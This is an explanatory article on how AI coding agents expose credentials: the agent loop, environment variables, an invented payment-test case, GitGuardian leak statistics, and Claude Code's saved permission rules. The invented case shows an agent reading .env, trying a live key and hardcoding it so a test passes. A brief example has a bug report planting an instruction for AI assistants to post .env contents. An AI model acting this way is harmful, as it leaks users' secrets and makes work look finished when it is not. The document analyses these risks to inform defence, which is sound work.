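# Secret and credential exposure when AI assistants write and run shell code

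## How a coding agent comes to handle secrets

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and act on the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two examples. A developer starts the agent in a project folder, describes a task in ordinary language and leaves some or all of the steps to it. Those steps often involve secrets, which are strings that grant access to whoever holds them, such as tokens, passwords, private keys and API keys (which a program sends when it calls another company's service). An agent may copy a secret into code or logs, and an attacker may trick it into sending the secret elsewhere. The access that lets an agent read secrets also lets it delete files and databases.

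Earlier programming assistants had little opportunity to handle secrets. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI programming tools into six levels, numbered zero to five, by what the tool may do without asking. At level zero it suggests the next line in an open file, and the developer accepts or rejects it. At level three the agent starts to run commands, tests and package installations itself, so a mistake can affect the developer's machine and the services connected to it. At level four a human reviews only the finished work. The level depends on how the tool is used, so the same agent is at level two when a developer approves each change and at level four when it runs unattended in the cloud.

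### Why possession is enough

Many of the secrets that developers use are bearer credentials, which means that the service checks the string and does not check who sent it. A payment company that receives a request with a working key will carry it out, whether the request came from the shop that owns the key or from someone who found the key in a log. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, point out that anyone can replay a long-lived token of this kind outside the agent, session and company it came from. (They work for Corvic AI, which offers a credential broker: a service outside the agent that adds the secret to an approved request, so that the agent never holds it.)

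With SSH, the usual way to log in to remote machines, the holder of a private key proves possession by signing a message and never sends the key itself. But anyone with a copy of the key file can sign too, unless a passphrase protects it.

A secret works until it expires or its owner revokes it. A secret is valid if the service it belongs to still accepts it when someone tests it. Owners can limit the harm from a stolen secret by giving it a short expiry time or narrow permissions. For example, a stolen key that can only read a product catalogue does much less harm than one that can issue refunds.

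### One turn, step by step

The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, runs the commands and applies permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness handles one turn, from the user's request to the agent's reply. Claude Code follows the same basic loop.

1. The harness assembles the context, which is the text the model receives at each step. At the start this holds general instructions, a list of the tools the model may ask for, the name of the current folder and the user's request. One of the tools in Codex is a shell, which takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit.
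2. The harness sends the context to the model provider's servers. The model answers with a message for the user or with a request to use a tool, for example to run `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of that file.
3. The harness decides whether the command may run. It may show a permission prompt, a question that asks the user to approve the command. It may find an allow rule, a stored rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt. Or it may leave the check to software: in recent versions of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, interactive sessions in the terminal start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking.
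4. The harness runs the command under the user's account and collects whatever it prints.
5. The harness adds the request and the output to the end of the context, and sends the whole context to the provider again.

The loop repeats until the model writes a message instead of asking for a tool, and a single turn can include hundreds of commands.

Because of the last step, what a command prints normally leaves the machine. It can stay there if Codex uses a model that runs locally, an option OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains. Codex also resends the conversation with every request, so if the third command prints a password, Codex sends it to the provider again with the fourth and fifth results. When the context grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may still contain the password.

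### Why the agent can read what its user can

What a program may read on an operating system depends mainly on the account it runs under. The harness starts its commands under the user's account, so they can open the files the user can. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

Some secrets reach the agent's commands without anyone opening a file. An environment variable is a named value that a program passes to every program it starts, and developers often use one to hold a secret. If someone sets a database password as an environment variable in a terminal and then launches an agent from that terminal, the harness receives the password and passes it on to each command unless a setting filters it out. The command `env` prints all the variables. According to the documentation of Bernstein, an open-source project, such a variable is exposed by default to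 the model, through command output; to the tools that the agent calls, some of which contact outside servers; to every program the agent starts; and in error messages or log lines that may end up on a shared dashboard.

By default, Codex passes all environment variables to the commands it runs. It also has a filter that drops variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, but the documented default for that filter has changed. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* listed it as on in May 2026, while *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of the same page, listed it as off in September. It is safer to set the filter explicitly, though even when on it doesn't drop `DATABASE_URL`, a common variable that often contains a password.

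Claude Code can also take environment variables from settings files. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, the `.claude/settings.json` file in the project folder applies to everyone working on the project and goes into source control. A key in that file therefore reaches every colleague who downloads the code.

Other secrets are stored in files. Many projects have a `.env` file, a plain list of variable names and values that the software loads when it starts. The user's home folder typically holds login details for cloud services, SSH keys and, depending on the settings, the agent's own login. Git, the program most developers use to record and share versions of their code, can store passwords in a file. Some people also put an access token in a repository's address, so `git remote -v`, a normally harmless command for checking where the code will go, prints the token.

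More credentials come in through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools such as a database or an issue tracker. A configuration file usually defines the connection, and users can write a tool's API key directly in that file.

The harness can restrict this access with its own rules. Claude Code has a setting that stops its file tools from reading outside the project, but it is off by default, which leaves such reads to the permission mode. A sandbox is a firmer barrier, in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a command can read, write and connect to. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default local sandbox in Codex keeps commands off the network. The model provider still receives their output, because the harness runs outside the sandbox and sends it.

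An agent may run on a CI runner, a machine that builds and tests code automatically, rather than on a person's computer. It then inherits the runner's credentials, which often include those for deploying software to live servers.

### A failing payment test

Exposure means that a secret reaches a place where someone not meant to have it could read it, whether or not anyone does. An invented case shows how one ordinary task can expose the same key several times. A small shop takes card payments through an outside company, and its developer keeps the key in the project's `.env` file:

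```
PAYMENTS_API_KEY=pay_live_EXAMPLE_4821
```

Git ignores this file, as is usual, so the key has left the developer's laptop only in requests to the payment company. The developer asks an agent to fix a failing payment test and commit the result. The agent runs the test and learns from the error that the payment company rejected a request without a key. The agent looks for one and runs `cat .env`.

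The key is now in the context and has been sent to the model provider. How long the provider keeps it depends on the contract. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Data usage* gave 30 days as the standard for Claude Code, and five years for users on individual plans who let the company train models on their data. Some business customers can arrange for no storage, but since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. The harness also keeps a record on the laptop. Anthropic warns that when a tool reads a `.env` file or a command prints a credential, Claude Code writes the value to a transcript, which it keeps for 30 days by default. The transcript is unencrypted and protected only by the operating system's file permissions, so any program running under the developer's account can read it. An employer may also have a copy, because Anthropic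 offers companies a Compliance API that captures transcripts of local sessions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives six years as the default storage period for these.

Next the agent checks whether the key works by running `curl`, a program for sending web requests, with the full key on the command line. Many systems let any account list running commands and their arguments, so other users on a shared server could see the key for the second or so that the request takes. On a single-user laptop, this step adds little exposure beyond another copy of the key in the transcript.

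The request succeeds, so the agent reruns the test with detailed logging on, setting `PAYMENTS_API_KEY` for that run only. The test passes and writes each request, including the key, to a log file. If the log stays on the laptop, roughly the same people can read it as can read the transcript. If the test runs on a CI runner, everyone who can open the build log can read the key, and if the developer attaches the log to a bug report, so can everyone who reads the report. A company may also collect telemetry from its agents. OpenAI says Codex can include a snippet of command output in this telemetry, though the export is off by default.

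The agent finally works out that the test never loads `.env`, and it repairs the test with this line:

```
api_key = os.getenv("PAYMENTS_API_KEY", "pay_live_EXAMPLE_4821")
```

The line of code reads the key from the environment variable if it is set and otherwise uses a hardcoded copy. The test now passes without anyone setting the variable by hand. For now, only people who can open the project folder, perhaps through a backup or a shared drive, can read the key, but it has moved from a file that git ignores to one that git tracks.

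Then the agent commits the change, as the developer asked. A commit is a permanent entry in the project's history, and it stays on the laptop until someone uploads it. After the upload, everyone with access to the repository can read the key, and if the repository is public, anyone can. Some code hosts have push protection, a check that rejects uploads containing a recognised secret, but it may miss a key in an unusual format. Removing the line in a later commit does not help much, because the old version remains in the history and in every copy others have downloaded.

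The agent could instead have told the developer that the test does not load the key, or replaced the payment company with a stand-in that needs no key. But nothing in the loop makes it choose the safer repair, and a passing test looks the same whichever repair it used.

### Careless generation, over-broad action and attack

The key written out in the test file is an example of careless generation. The model put the secret itself into the code, where a careful programmer would have put only a reference to it. A tool that only suggests lines of code, without shell access, can make the same mistake. A person can too, which is why a key in a public repository is poor evidence of who or what put it there.

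Trying a live key against the real payment service is closer to over-broad action in ordinary work. The agent was pursuing the task its user had set, but it used more of its access than the task required. The same is true of an agent that deletes a database to clear an error. Whether an action is too broad is partly a matter of judgement, since some developers would have wanted the agent to test the key and others would have been appalled.

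In an attack, someone else tries to get the secret, usually through prompt injection, in which the agent reads text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. Suppose that the agent, while looking into the failed test, had opened a bug report in which a stranger had written that AI assistants must post the contents of `.env` as a comment. The user's request and the stranger's text arrive in the same context. The harness labels the source of each, but the model still has to give those labels their proper weight. If the model obeys the stranger, it sends data to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration.

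Evidence about agents and secrets often doesn't separate prompt injection from ordinary model error. Kenney and colleagues, for instance, divide the path from a secret's first appearance to its misuse into five stages and put both causes in the same stage. That is reasonable for their purpose, because keeping the key away from the agent helps against both. It is less useful for choosing among other defences. A scanner that rejects commits containing keys can catch a key carelessly left in a test file, but not one posted in a comment. The causes can also combine. If an agent carelessly leaves a key in a build log, an attacker can take it without having to deceive the agent.

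Exposure of a secret does not prove misuse. A key-shaped string in a repository may be a dummy, or its owner may have revoked it. If the service accepts the key, a stranger could have used it, but an investigator needs further evidence to show that someone did, such as payments the shop never made. Kenney and colleagues make this distinction when discussing an incident from June 2024. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that its users had stored with it and advised those affected to replace them. The disclosure does not establish that the intruder took every secret or misused them.

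A lack of evidence of misuse is weak reassurance, however. Copying a key leaves the original in place, and a thief's requests may look much like the shop's own in the payment company's records. An owner who learns of an exposure would be prudent to replace the key without waiting for signs of misuse.

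## How often AI-written commits contain secrets

Anyone can count mistakes like the hardcoded key in the payment test if the commits are public. GitGuardian, a French company that sells software for finding secrets, has done so since 2021 on GitHub, the largest code host. Its latest report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (March 2026), counted 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion public commits from 2025. Secrets rose by 34% over 2024 and commits by 43%, so the average commit contained slightly fewer secrets, even though AI-written code spread quickly that year. The record total is therefore poor evidence against coding agents.

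GitGuardian used commit metadata to identify AI-assisted commits. It counts a commit if an agent made it under the agent's own GitHub account, or if a person made it and the commit message has a `Co-Authored-By` line with the email address of a known AI tool. Claude Code normally adds this line to commits it helps with. GitGuardian published a leak rate only for Claude Code. Commits with Claude Code's line rose from 22 in January 2025 to 2.16 million in December. They made up 0.4% of the year's commits and 0.9% of the leaks.

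Overall, 3.2% of Claude Code's commits leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all public commits. Its monthly rate climbed to 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, then fell to 13 by December, level with the human rate. GitGuardian connects the fall with the release of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in late September. That is plausible, but the rate peaked in August, so it was probably already falling before the release. Claude Code's users must also have changed as it grew from 22 commits a month to two million.

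Many retellings omit the fall in the leak rate. For example, OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that mentions only the doubling of the leak rate by AI tools. GitGuardian also omits the fall from the text of its own blog summary, though it warns readers against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) does report the convergence, but its headline applies a result about one agent to all of them.

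### Checking the arithmetic

The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent. The yearly rate of 3.2% is 32 per 1,000, but the highest monthly rate was 31, in August, and an average can't exceed its highest month. The gap is too large to be rounding once the months are weighted by their number of commits. Claude Code accounted for 0.4% of 1.94 billion commits, or about 7.8 million, and 2.16 million of those were made in December, when the rate was 13 per 1,000. Even if every other month had matched August's rate, the yearly average would have been only about 26 per 1,000.

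A difference in units doesn't obviously explain the mismatch. If 3.2% is the share of commits with at least one secret, while the monthly curve counts secrets, the mismatch gets worse. One commit can contain several secrets, so the share of leaking commits can't exceed the average number of secrets per commit.

The 1.5% is probably the number of secrets per 100 commits, although GitGuardian describes it as the share of commits containing a credential. Dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits gives 1.5 per 100. The share of commits containing a credential would be that high only if hardly any commit contained more than one secret, which is unlikely because a single `.env` file often holds several. The 3.2% is probably also a number of secrets per 100 commits, because 0.9% of all the secrets is about 258,000, and dividing that by 7.8 million commits gives 3.3 per 100.

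The yearly figures agree with each other, and the monthly figures are lower for both AI-written and human-written commits. GitGuardian's ratio for August implies a human rate of about 13 per 1,000, the same as in December, whereas the yearly totals give nearly 15. Perhaps the company removed more from the monthly data. It excludes repositories with abnormal leak rates, such as those where a program repeatedly commits the same thing, but it doesn't explain which figures this affects or define the unit of the percentages.

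Some of GitGuardian's detectors look for the known format of a particular service's keys. Others look for passwords and private keys with no fixed format. These produce more false alarms, so a machine-learning filter removes strings that look harmless in context, including some test and dummy credentials. GitGuardian puts the filter's precision at about 99% but gives no separate figure for AI-written code, which contains many made-up passwords, as the tests below show. The filter affects the totals considerably. *The 2025 State of Secrets Sprawl* (2025) counted nearly 24 million secrets for 2024, but the count fell to about 21 million after GitGuardian reprocessed the old data for the new edition. GitHub's own count for 2024 was 39 million leaks.

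The ratios hold up better than the levels:

| Measure | Claude Code | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly percentage | 3.2% | 1.5% (all public commits) | 2.1 |
| Share of the year's total | 0.9% of leaks | 0.4% of commits | 2.3 |
| August, secrets per 1,000 commits | 31 | about 13 (human commits) | 2.4 |
| December, secrets per 1,000 commits | 13 | 13 (human commits) | 1.0 |

Over all of 2025, a commit with Claude Code's trailer contained roughly twice as many detected secrets as an average commit, but by December it contained about the same number. The rate of 13 per 1,000 may not apply to a company's private code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitors, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

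### What else could explain the gap

From April onward, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) also found in *Agentic Much?* that commits made with agents are larger. If a commit has twice as many secrets and twice as many lines, the rate per line is the same, so commit size alone could account for most of the yearly gap. It might also account for the fall, but GitGuardian contradicts itself on this point, writing that Claude Code's commits "remain consistently larger" and, a few paragraphs later, that the line counts had evened out by the end of the year. If the commits were still twice as long in December, Claude Code was leaking half as many secrets per line as people were, but if they had shrunk to human size, its rate per line may hardly have changed all year.

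Developers' inexperience could also explain part of the gap. GitGuardian reports that 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. If beginners were more likely both to use Claude Code and to commit a key, commits made with Claude Code would contain secrets more often even if the model itself added no risk. GitGuardian doesn't give rates by experience, so its figures can't show how much of the gap this explains.

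The services that projects connect to also affect the measured leak rate. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It says that keys from young companies are more likely to get past GitHub's push protection, which blocks well-known types of key before they are uploaded and enter the statistics. If AI-built projects use more new services, this inflates their leak rate compared with that of equally careless developers who use established services. But GitGuardian's scanner also misses keys that it has no detector for (it added 105 detectors during the year), which would make the same projects look too clean. The net effect could go either way.

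The comparison group also contains AI-written code, because a commit without a mark counts as human. *Agentic Very Much* (2026), a guide for teams that use Codex CLI, treats switching off the tool's trailer as bad practice and puts the accuracy of detection without trailers at only about 60%. The analyst firm RedMonk therefore presents its count of marked commits as a minimum, and adds that a rise may partly reflect tools that have started to add marks. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 heavily used repositories, where the marked share rose from 0.48% of commits in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. In a survey used for DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, developers estimated AI's share of code at 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026. The survey covered different projects and measured code rather than commits, but the size of the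 gap suggests a lot of unmarked AI use.

Unmarked AI use would hide part of any real difference between AI and human commits. If a quarter of the commits counted as human were AI-written and leaked secrets at twice that group's average rate, as Claude Code's did, the rest would leak at two thirds of the average. AI commits would then leak at three times the human rate instead of twice. That correction is probably too large for 2025, and it disappears in December, when Claude Code's commits and those counted as human leaked at the same rate.

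GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in a high leak rate, which helps it sell scanners. That interest is more visible in the headlines than in the data, since the company did publish the fall. But it uses its own detectors and filters, so outsiders can't easily repeat the count.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) reported a 40% higher leak rate in repositories that use an AI assistant. This older figure still circulates, but it rests on a weaker comparison. The company sampled about 20,000 public repositories where GitHub's assistant, Copilot, was active and found at least one leaked secret in 6.4% of them, against 4.6% of all public repositories. Nothing shows that Copilot wrote the lines containing the secrets, and a busy repository has more chances to leak than an abandoned one. GitGuardian also found leaks in 5.1% of repositories with a secrets manager, a tool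 for keeping secrets out of code, but it warned against that comparison because such repositories are more likely to handle secrets at all. The same warning applies to the Copilot repositories, though GitGuardian didn't repeat it there.

These figures describe 2025, when agents wrote far less public code than they do now. LangPop's *The AI coding tool index* (2026) estimates that 9.4 million commits carried Claude Code's trailer in July 2026 alone, more than in the entire year GitGuardian studied. In data to 1 December, Amplifying (2026) found an agent's mark on 17.8% of a sample of 1,990 recent pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes) on public GitHub. The December 2025 rate is a better starting point for today's agents than the yearly average, but it is a year old.

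### Why models write keys into code

Models learn to write code from examples, many of which contain keys. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports finding about 12,000 working keys and passwords in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that AI companies use for training. (Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes the secret scanner TruffleHog.) Official documentation contains similar examples. The payment company Stripe recommended putting the key in the code when Leon checked in 2024, and GitGuardian found popular setup guides for MCP servers that show keys written directly in the configuration.

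Training explains why a model puts a string where a reference should be, but not how that string comes to be a working key. A model can't guess a working key, so the key must usually be in the context already. The user may have pasted it into the conversation, which is common enough that *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of code from real ChatGPT conversations, analyzes the keys and other secrets in users' prompts. Or the agent may have read the key from a file or a program's output. Existing secret detectors don't cover keys that reach the context through printed output, according to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of skills (packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent).

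A model can also reproduce a key that it memorised in training. GitGuardian's *Yes GitHub Copilot can leak secrets* recounts an early experiment in which researchers extracted candidate keys from Copilot and matched at least 200 of them (7.4%) to real hardcoded secrets on GitHub. They didn't check whether any still worked. This is now mostly a past problem, and it adds little new exposure because the matched keys could already be found on GitHub.

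The third cause is that users want code that runs immediately, as the payment test did once the key was hardcoded. People who ask for a finished app in a single request are often the least able to set an environment variable themselves.

### Tests of generated code

Researchers can avoid the confounders in GitHub data by giving models the same task and reading the code they write. Leon (2024), in *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys*, asked popular models for two short Python programs, one to send a Slack message and one to charge a dollar through Stripe. Most of the models hardcoded the credential, though the newest did best. Models often hardcoded it even for Slack, whose documentation recommended an environment variable, so the documentation can't have been the only cause.

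Leon then gave the same requests to GPT-4o through Copilot in the code editor VS Code. In the editing view, the model used environment variables. In the chat view, it hardcoded the credentials. A filter detected the problem, but the editor only added a small note reading "1 vulnerability". The same model can therefore be safe or unsafe depending on the program around it. The models in this test are two years old, and the test doesn't show how often current models hardcode credentials.

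*Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) covers 20,656 complete web apps that a researcher at Invicti, which sells a security scanner for web applications, generated with models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts asked for production-ready software, and the researcher did not edit the code. The string `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 of the apps, or 5.7%. Each model reused its own set of common strings across apps, and Invicti attributes these strings to the training data.

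These secrets are mostly default values the model made up, so committing them to a repository doesn't put anyone's existing account at risk. They become dangerous when someone puts the app online without changing them. Many web apps give each user a signed token at login that records who the user is and what they may do. Anyone who knows the signing key can forge one. In a restaurant-ordering app GPT-5 generated, the key was `supersecretjwt`, the most common one in GPT-5's apps. The researcher logged in as a customer, changed the role in the token to administrator, signed it with the guessed key and got into the dashboard.

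Invicti's count comes from single requests to a model, with no agent running, testing and repairing the code. It covers only one notorious string, not all hardcoded secrets, so 5.7% is a minimum. The researcher found the code better than earlier assistants' code in most other respects, with far fewer of the classic flaws.

A smaller test in 2026 had similar results. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*, the security-testing service Xint had AI build one app from a careful specification and another from a casual request, and rework an existing one. Xint found 434 exploitable flaws, 23 of them critical. Hardcoded or default secrets accounted for 11 of the critical flaws, more than any other type. The test covered too few apps to give a rate, but the results suggest that this problem has persisted longer than several others. Injection flaws, which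 let an attacker slip commands into a database query, had almost disappeared.

### AI-built apps on the public web

AI-built apps can also expose secrets when their code isn't on GitHub, because a browser downloads part of each app to run it. For *Echoes of AI Exposure*, the security company RedHunt Labs scanned about 130,000 sites built with 13 platforms that generate websites from plain-language requests. It found at least one secret on about 26,000 of them, or one in five.

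That proportion is almost certainly too high if a secret means a string that grants access. More than 16,000 of the credentials were for Firebase, Google's service for running an app's database and logins. According to Google's documentation, Firebase API keys are not secrets. They identify the project, and separate rules control who can read the data. Badly written rules expose the data even if the key is hidden. The scan also found sensitive keys, including ones for OpenAI, Stripe and the voice service ElevenLabs. RedHunt Labs observes that users often give a key to the AI platform, which then builds it into the public page.

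Some Google API keys became sensitive after developers had already published them. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Google used one key format for several services and for years told developers to paste keys for services such as Maps into their web pages. When someone switched on Gemini, Google's AI model service, in the same project, an old Maps key could start to work for Gemini too, without any warning. Anyone who copied the key from the page could then read files uploaded to Gemini and run up charges. Leon found 2,863 such keys in a web archive from November 2025. In RedHunt Labs' scan, about 300 of the Google keys worked on Gemini. A scanner that checks only the format can't tell these keys from harmless ones.

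A user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, described on Google's developer forum how an agent can publish a key that was meant to be secret. The author of *Security post-mortem & suggestion* is a physician and product manager, not a professional developer, who was building a medical app. They had told the agent to flag unsafe practices and propose safer alternatives, and the agent had confirmed the instructions in writing. The app's configuration nevertheless came to include a passage like this:

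```
define: {
  'process.env.GEMINI_API_KEY': JSON.stringify(process.env.GEMINI_API_KEY)
}
```

Vite, the tool that turns the source code into files for the browser, replaces the name on the left with the value on the right. That value is the key, which Vite reads from an environment variable on the developer's machine. The finished JavaScript therefore contains the full key, and every visitor downloads it. Someone found the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges. The author accepts responsibility for deploying the app, and the post is the only account of what the agent did.

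The source code in this case contains no secret, only a reference to an environment variable, as good practice recommends, so a scan of the commits would have found nothing wrong. GitGuardian's method can't count leaks of this kind. The safe design keeps the key on a server that forwards the browser's requests to Gemini.

According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Gemini began to reject unrestricted keys in June 2026, and Google planned to replace all standard keys by September with a new type that works only for Gemini by default. These changes stop a Maps key from also working for Gemini, but they wouldn't stop an agent from building a Gemini key into a web page. Google also promises to block leaked keys of the new type quickly, which matters because one developer reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a theft.

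### Measuring a team's own rate

A team with a few thousand commits can get a more useful number than any of these, because it knows its own developers and can check each finding. It first needs to identify the commits an agent helped with. CHAOSS, a project that develops measures for open-source work, has a library that finds declared AI use in commits. The figures above for heavily used packages came from this library. The team should keep attribution on in every agent throughout the measurement period, and group commits of uncertain origin separately instead of counting them as human.

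Next, the team runs one version of one scanner over the lines that each commit added, and counts each secret only where it first appears. Someone then has to read the findings, because half of them could be false positives. In a comparison that GitHub cites, 75% of the findings from GitHub's scanner were real secrets, compared with 46% for the next best tool. Sorting the real ones into keys for live services, default values such as `supersecretkey`, and test credentials helps because these need different responses.

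The share of commits with at least one secret and the number of secrets per 1,000 added lines are both worth calculating. If a larger share of the agent's commits contain secrets but the number per 1,000 lines is the same, the agent's commits are probably just bigger. Comparing commits by the same people in the same repositories removes much of the effect of differences in experience and in the services used.

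Small samples will give misleading comparisons between AI-written and human commits. If 1.5% of human commits leak a secret, a team needs about 1,500 commits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if a few developers account for most of the leaks. A smaller team can still learn something by reviewing every leak and noting where the key came from.

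The history also omits any secrets a scanner blocked before the commit or the upload. The team should count those rejections too, or it will underestimate how often the agent mishandles secrets. If the project produces a website or an app, the team should scan the built files as well as the source, because the Gemini key would have turned up in the built files.

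## Secrets left in the agent's own files and uploads

A project can expose a secret even when its code contains none, because the harness writes its own files. These files store settings, connection details for outside tools and records of past sessions. Some sit in the project folder beside the code, and a developer who carefully reviews the agent's code may never open them.

### How "don't ask again" saves a key

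In the payment example, suppose the developer uses Claude Code with permission prompts on. The agent wants to run the test with the key set, so the harness shows this command and asks for approval:

```
PAYMENTS_API_KEY=pay_live_EXAMPLE_4821 pytest tests/test_payments.py
```

The developer expects to see the same question many more times and chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then stores an allow rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project folder. As Blanco explains in *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto* (2026), the rule can be a pattern, such as `npm test *`, or the exact text of one command. With an exact rule, the file now contains the key:

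```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(PAYMENTS_API_KEY=pay_live_EXAMPLE_4821 pytest tests/test_payments.py)"
    ]
  }
}
```

A saved rule stays until someone removes it, so secrets accumulate. Jim Christian's *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026) describes a routine clean-up that found 37 saved entries containing credentials, six of which needed replacing at once. The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for the file in November 2026. Cornelißen's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) reports that Apiiro found a secret in one in ten copies larger than 8 KB, but in fewer than one in 500 copies under 500 bytes.

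Claude Code has a safeguard against committing this file. On creating it inside a repository, the harness puts an entry in the user's global ignore list, which tells git on that computer to leave the file out of commits. It doesn't add the file to the project's own `.gitignore`, which travels with the code. Cornelißen lists three situations in which the global list fails:

- The folder becomes a git repository only after Claude Code has written the file.
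- Someone works on the project on another computer, where the global list has no such entry.
- An earlier commit already includes the file. Git then keeps tracking it and picks up each new rule.

Claude Code's instructions to the model about commits name `.env` and `credentials.json` as files to be careful with, but not the settings file.

### Settings files in npm packages

The file can also leak through a software package. When a developer publishes to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, npm bundles the project folder into an archive that anyone can download. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* points out that npm doesn't exclude the `.claude/` folder by default or warn that it's included. The global git ignore list doesn't keep the folder out of the package, because npm doesn't read that list.

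Lakera, a security company, wrote a program that followed npm's feed of new and updated packages and opened each archive. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 contained the settings file. Lakera found credentials in 33 of these files, from 30 packages. That is about one in 13 of the settings files and about one in 1,550 of all the packages. Some of the credentials were tokens for publishing to npm, which a thief could use to release a malicious version of someone else's package.

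TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* calls these "live credentials", but Lakera doesn't describe testing them, so the number of working keys in the 33 files is unknown. Lakera's findings also include passwords for test accounts on developers' own machines, which would be of little use to a stranger.

### Apiiro's count on GitHub

Apiiro's search from 1 to 3 November 2026 covered many more files and found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public repositories. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) mixes counts of files with counts of secrets in its breakdown, so the table separates them. The table's figure of 426 comes from subtraction.

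| Where Apiiro found secrets | Files searched | Files with a secret | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current copies of `settings.local.json` | 104,185 | 1,122 | 1,379 |
| Only in older versions of that file | not given | not given | 734 |
| Shared `settings.json`, transcripts and other places | 76,011 (`settings.json` only) | 298 (`settings.json` only) | 426 |
| Total | | | 2,539 |

The 1,122 local settings files contained 1,379 secrets, and another 1,160 secrets were elsewhere, for a total of 2,539. Some news reports confuse the number of files with the number of secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the settings files, which would make the total 2,282.

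Apiiro counted a string as a real secret if it matched a known provider's key format (636 of the 1,379) or if it was a password or token for a publicly reachable server (743). Blanco adds that an automated AI reviewer confirmed each candidate. Apiiro didn't try any of them, so they are plausible secrets that may not be valid. One organisation that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live.

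The 1,122 files are 1.1% of the public copies, all of which had already got past the global ignore list. This figure excludes private repositories and isn't the share of Claude Code users who have exposed a secret. Lakera's rate of one in 13 is about seven times as high, possibly because people who publish packages approve more commands that contain tokens. Lakera also counted local test passwords, which Apiiro's definition would mostly exclude.

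Many of the secrets Apiiro found would be serious if they still worked. More than a third of the 1,379 give direct access to a database. These are 379 database passwords and 122 powerful keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. One is the owner's password for a database of medical records. In half of the repositories, at least 217 days had passed since someone first committed the file. Two widely used scanners both missed 215 of the 1,122 files, partly because a password in the middle of a command looks like an ordinary word.

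Apiiro sells security products, but its explanation of the cause is easy to check. It reproduced the behaviour with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which suggests that the harness, not the model, is responsible. Of the 16 coding agents it compared, Claude Code was the only one it confirmed writes complete approved commands to a project file by default.

### Anthropic's response

According to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), a user had filed a bug report about the problem in August 2025, and a bot closed it the following January after 60 days without activity. Three more reports followed, and Anthropic didn't reply to any of them.

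Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, responded on the discussion site Hacker News on 7 November 2026 that Claude Code had not removed secrets from saved rules in the past and that the team was looking into prevention. Cherny also argued that because Claude Code makes git ignore the file when creating it, people must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand.

That explanation doesn't cover the cases in which the global ignore list fails. It also fits poorly with Apiiro's finding that in 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro concludes that Claude often commits the file itself. The co-author line shows that many of these commits were not purely manual, but it doesn't show who decided to include the file, since some users tell the agent to commit everything.

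Cherny recommended auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands and the user sees fewer prompts. This should reduce the number of saved rules, though switching modes doesn't delete the old ones. A reader pointed out that auto mode can still prompt the user about a sensitive command and save it. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) reports that Cherny called this a "good catch". Auto mode may well prompt the user about commands that contain a password.

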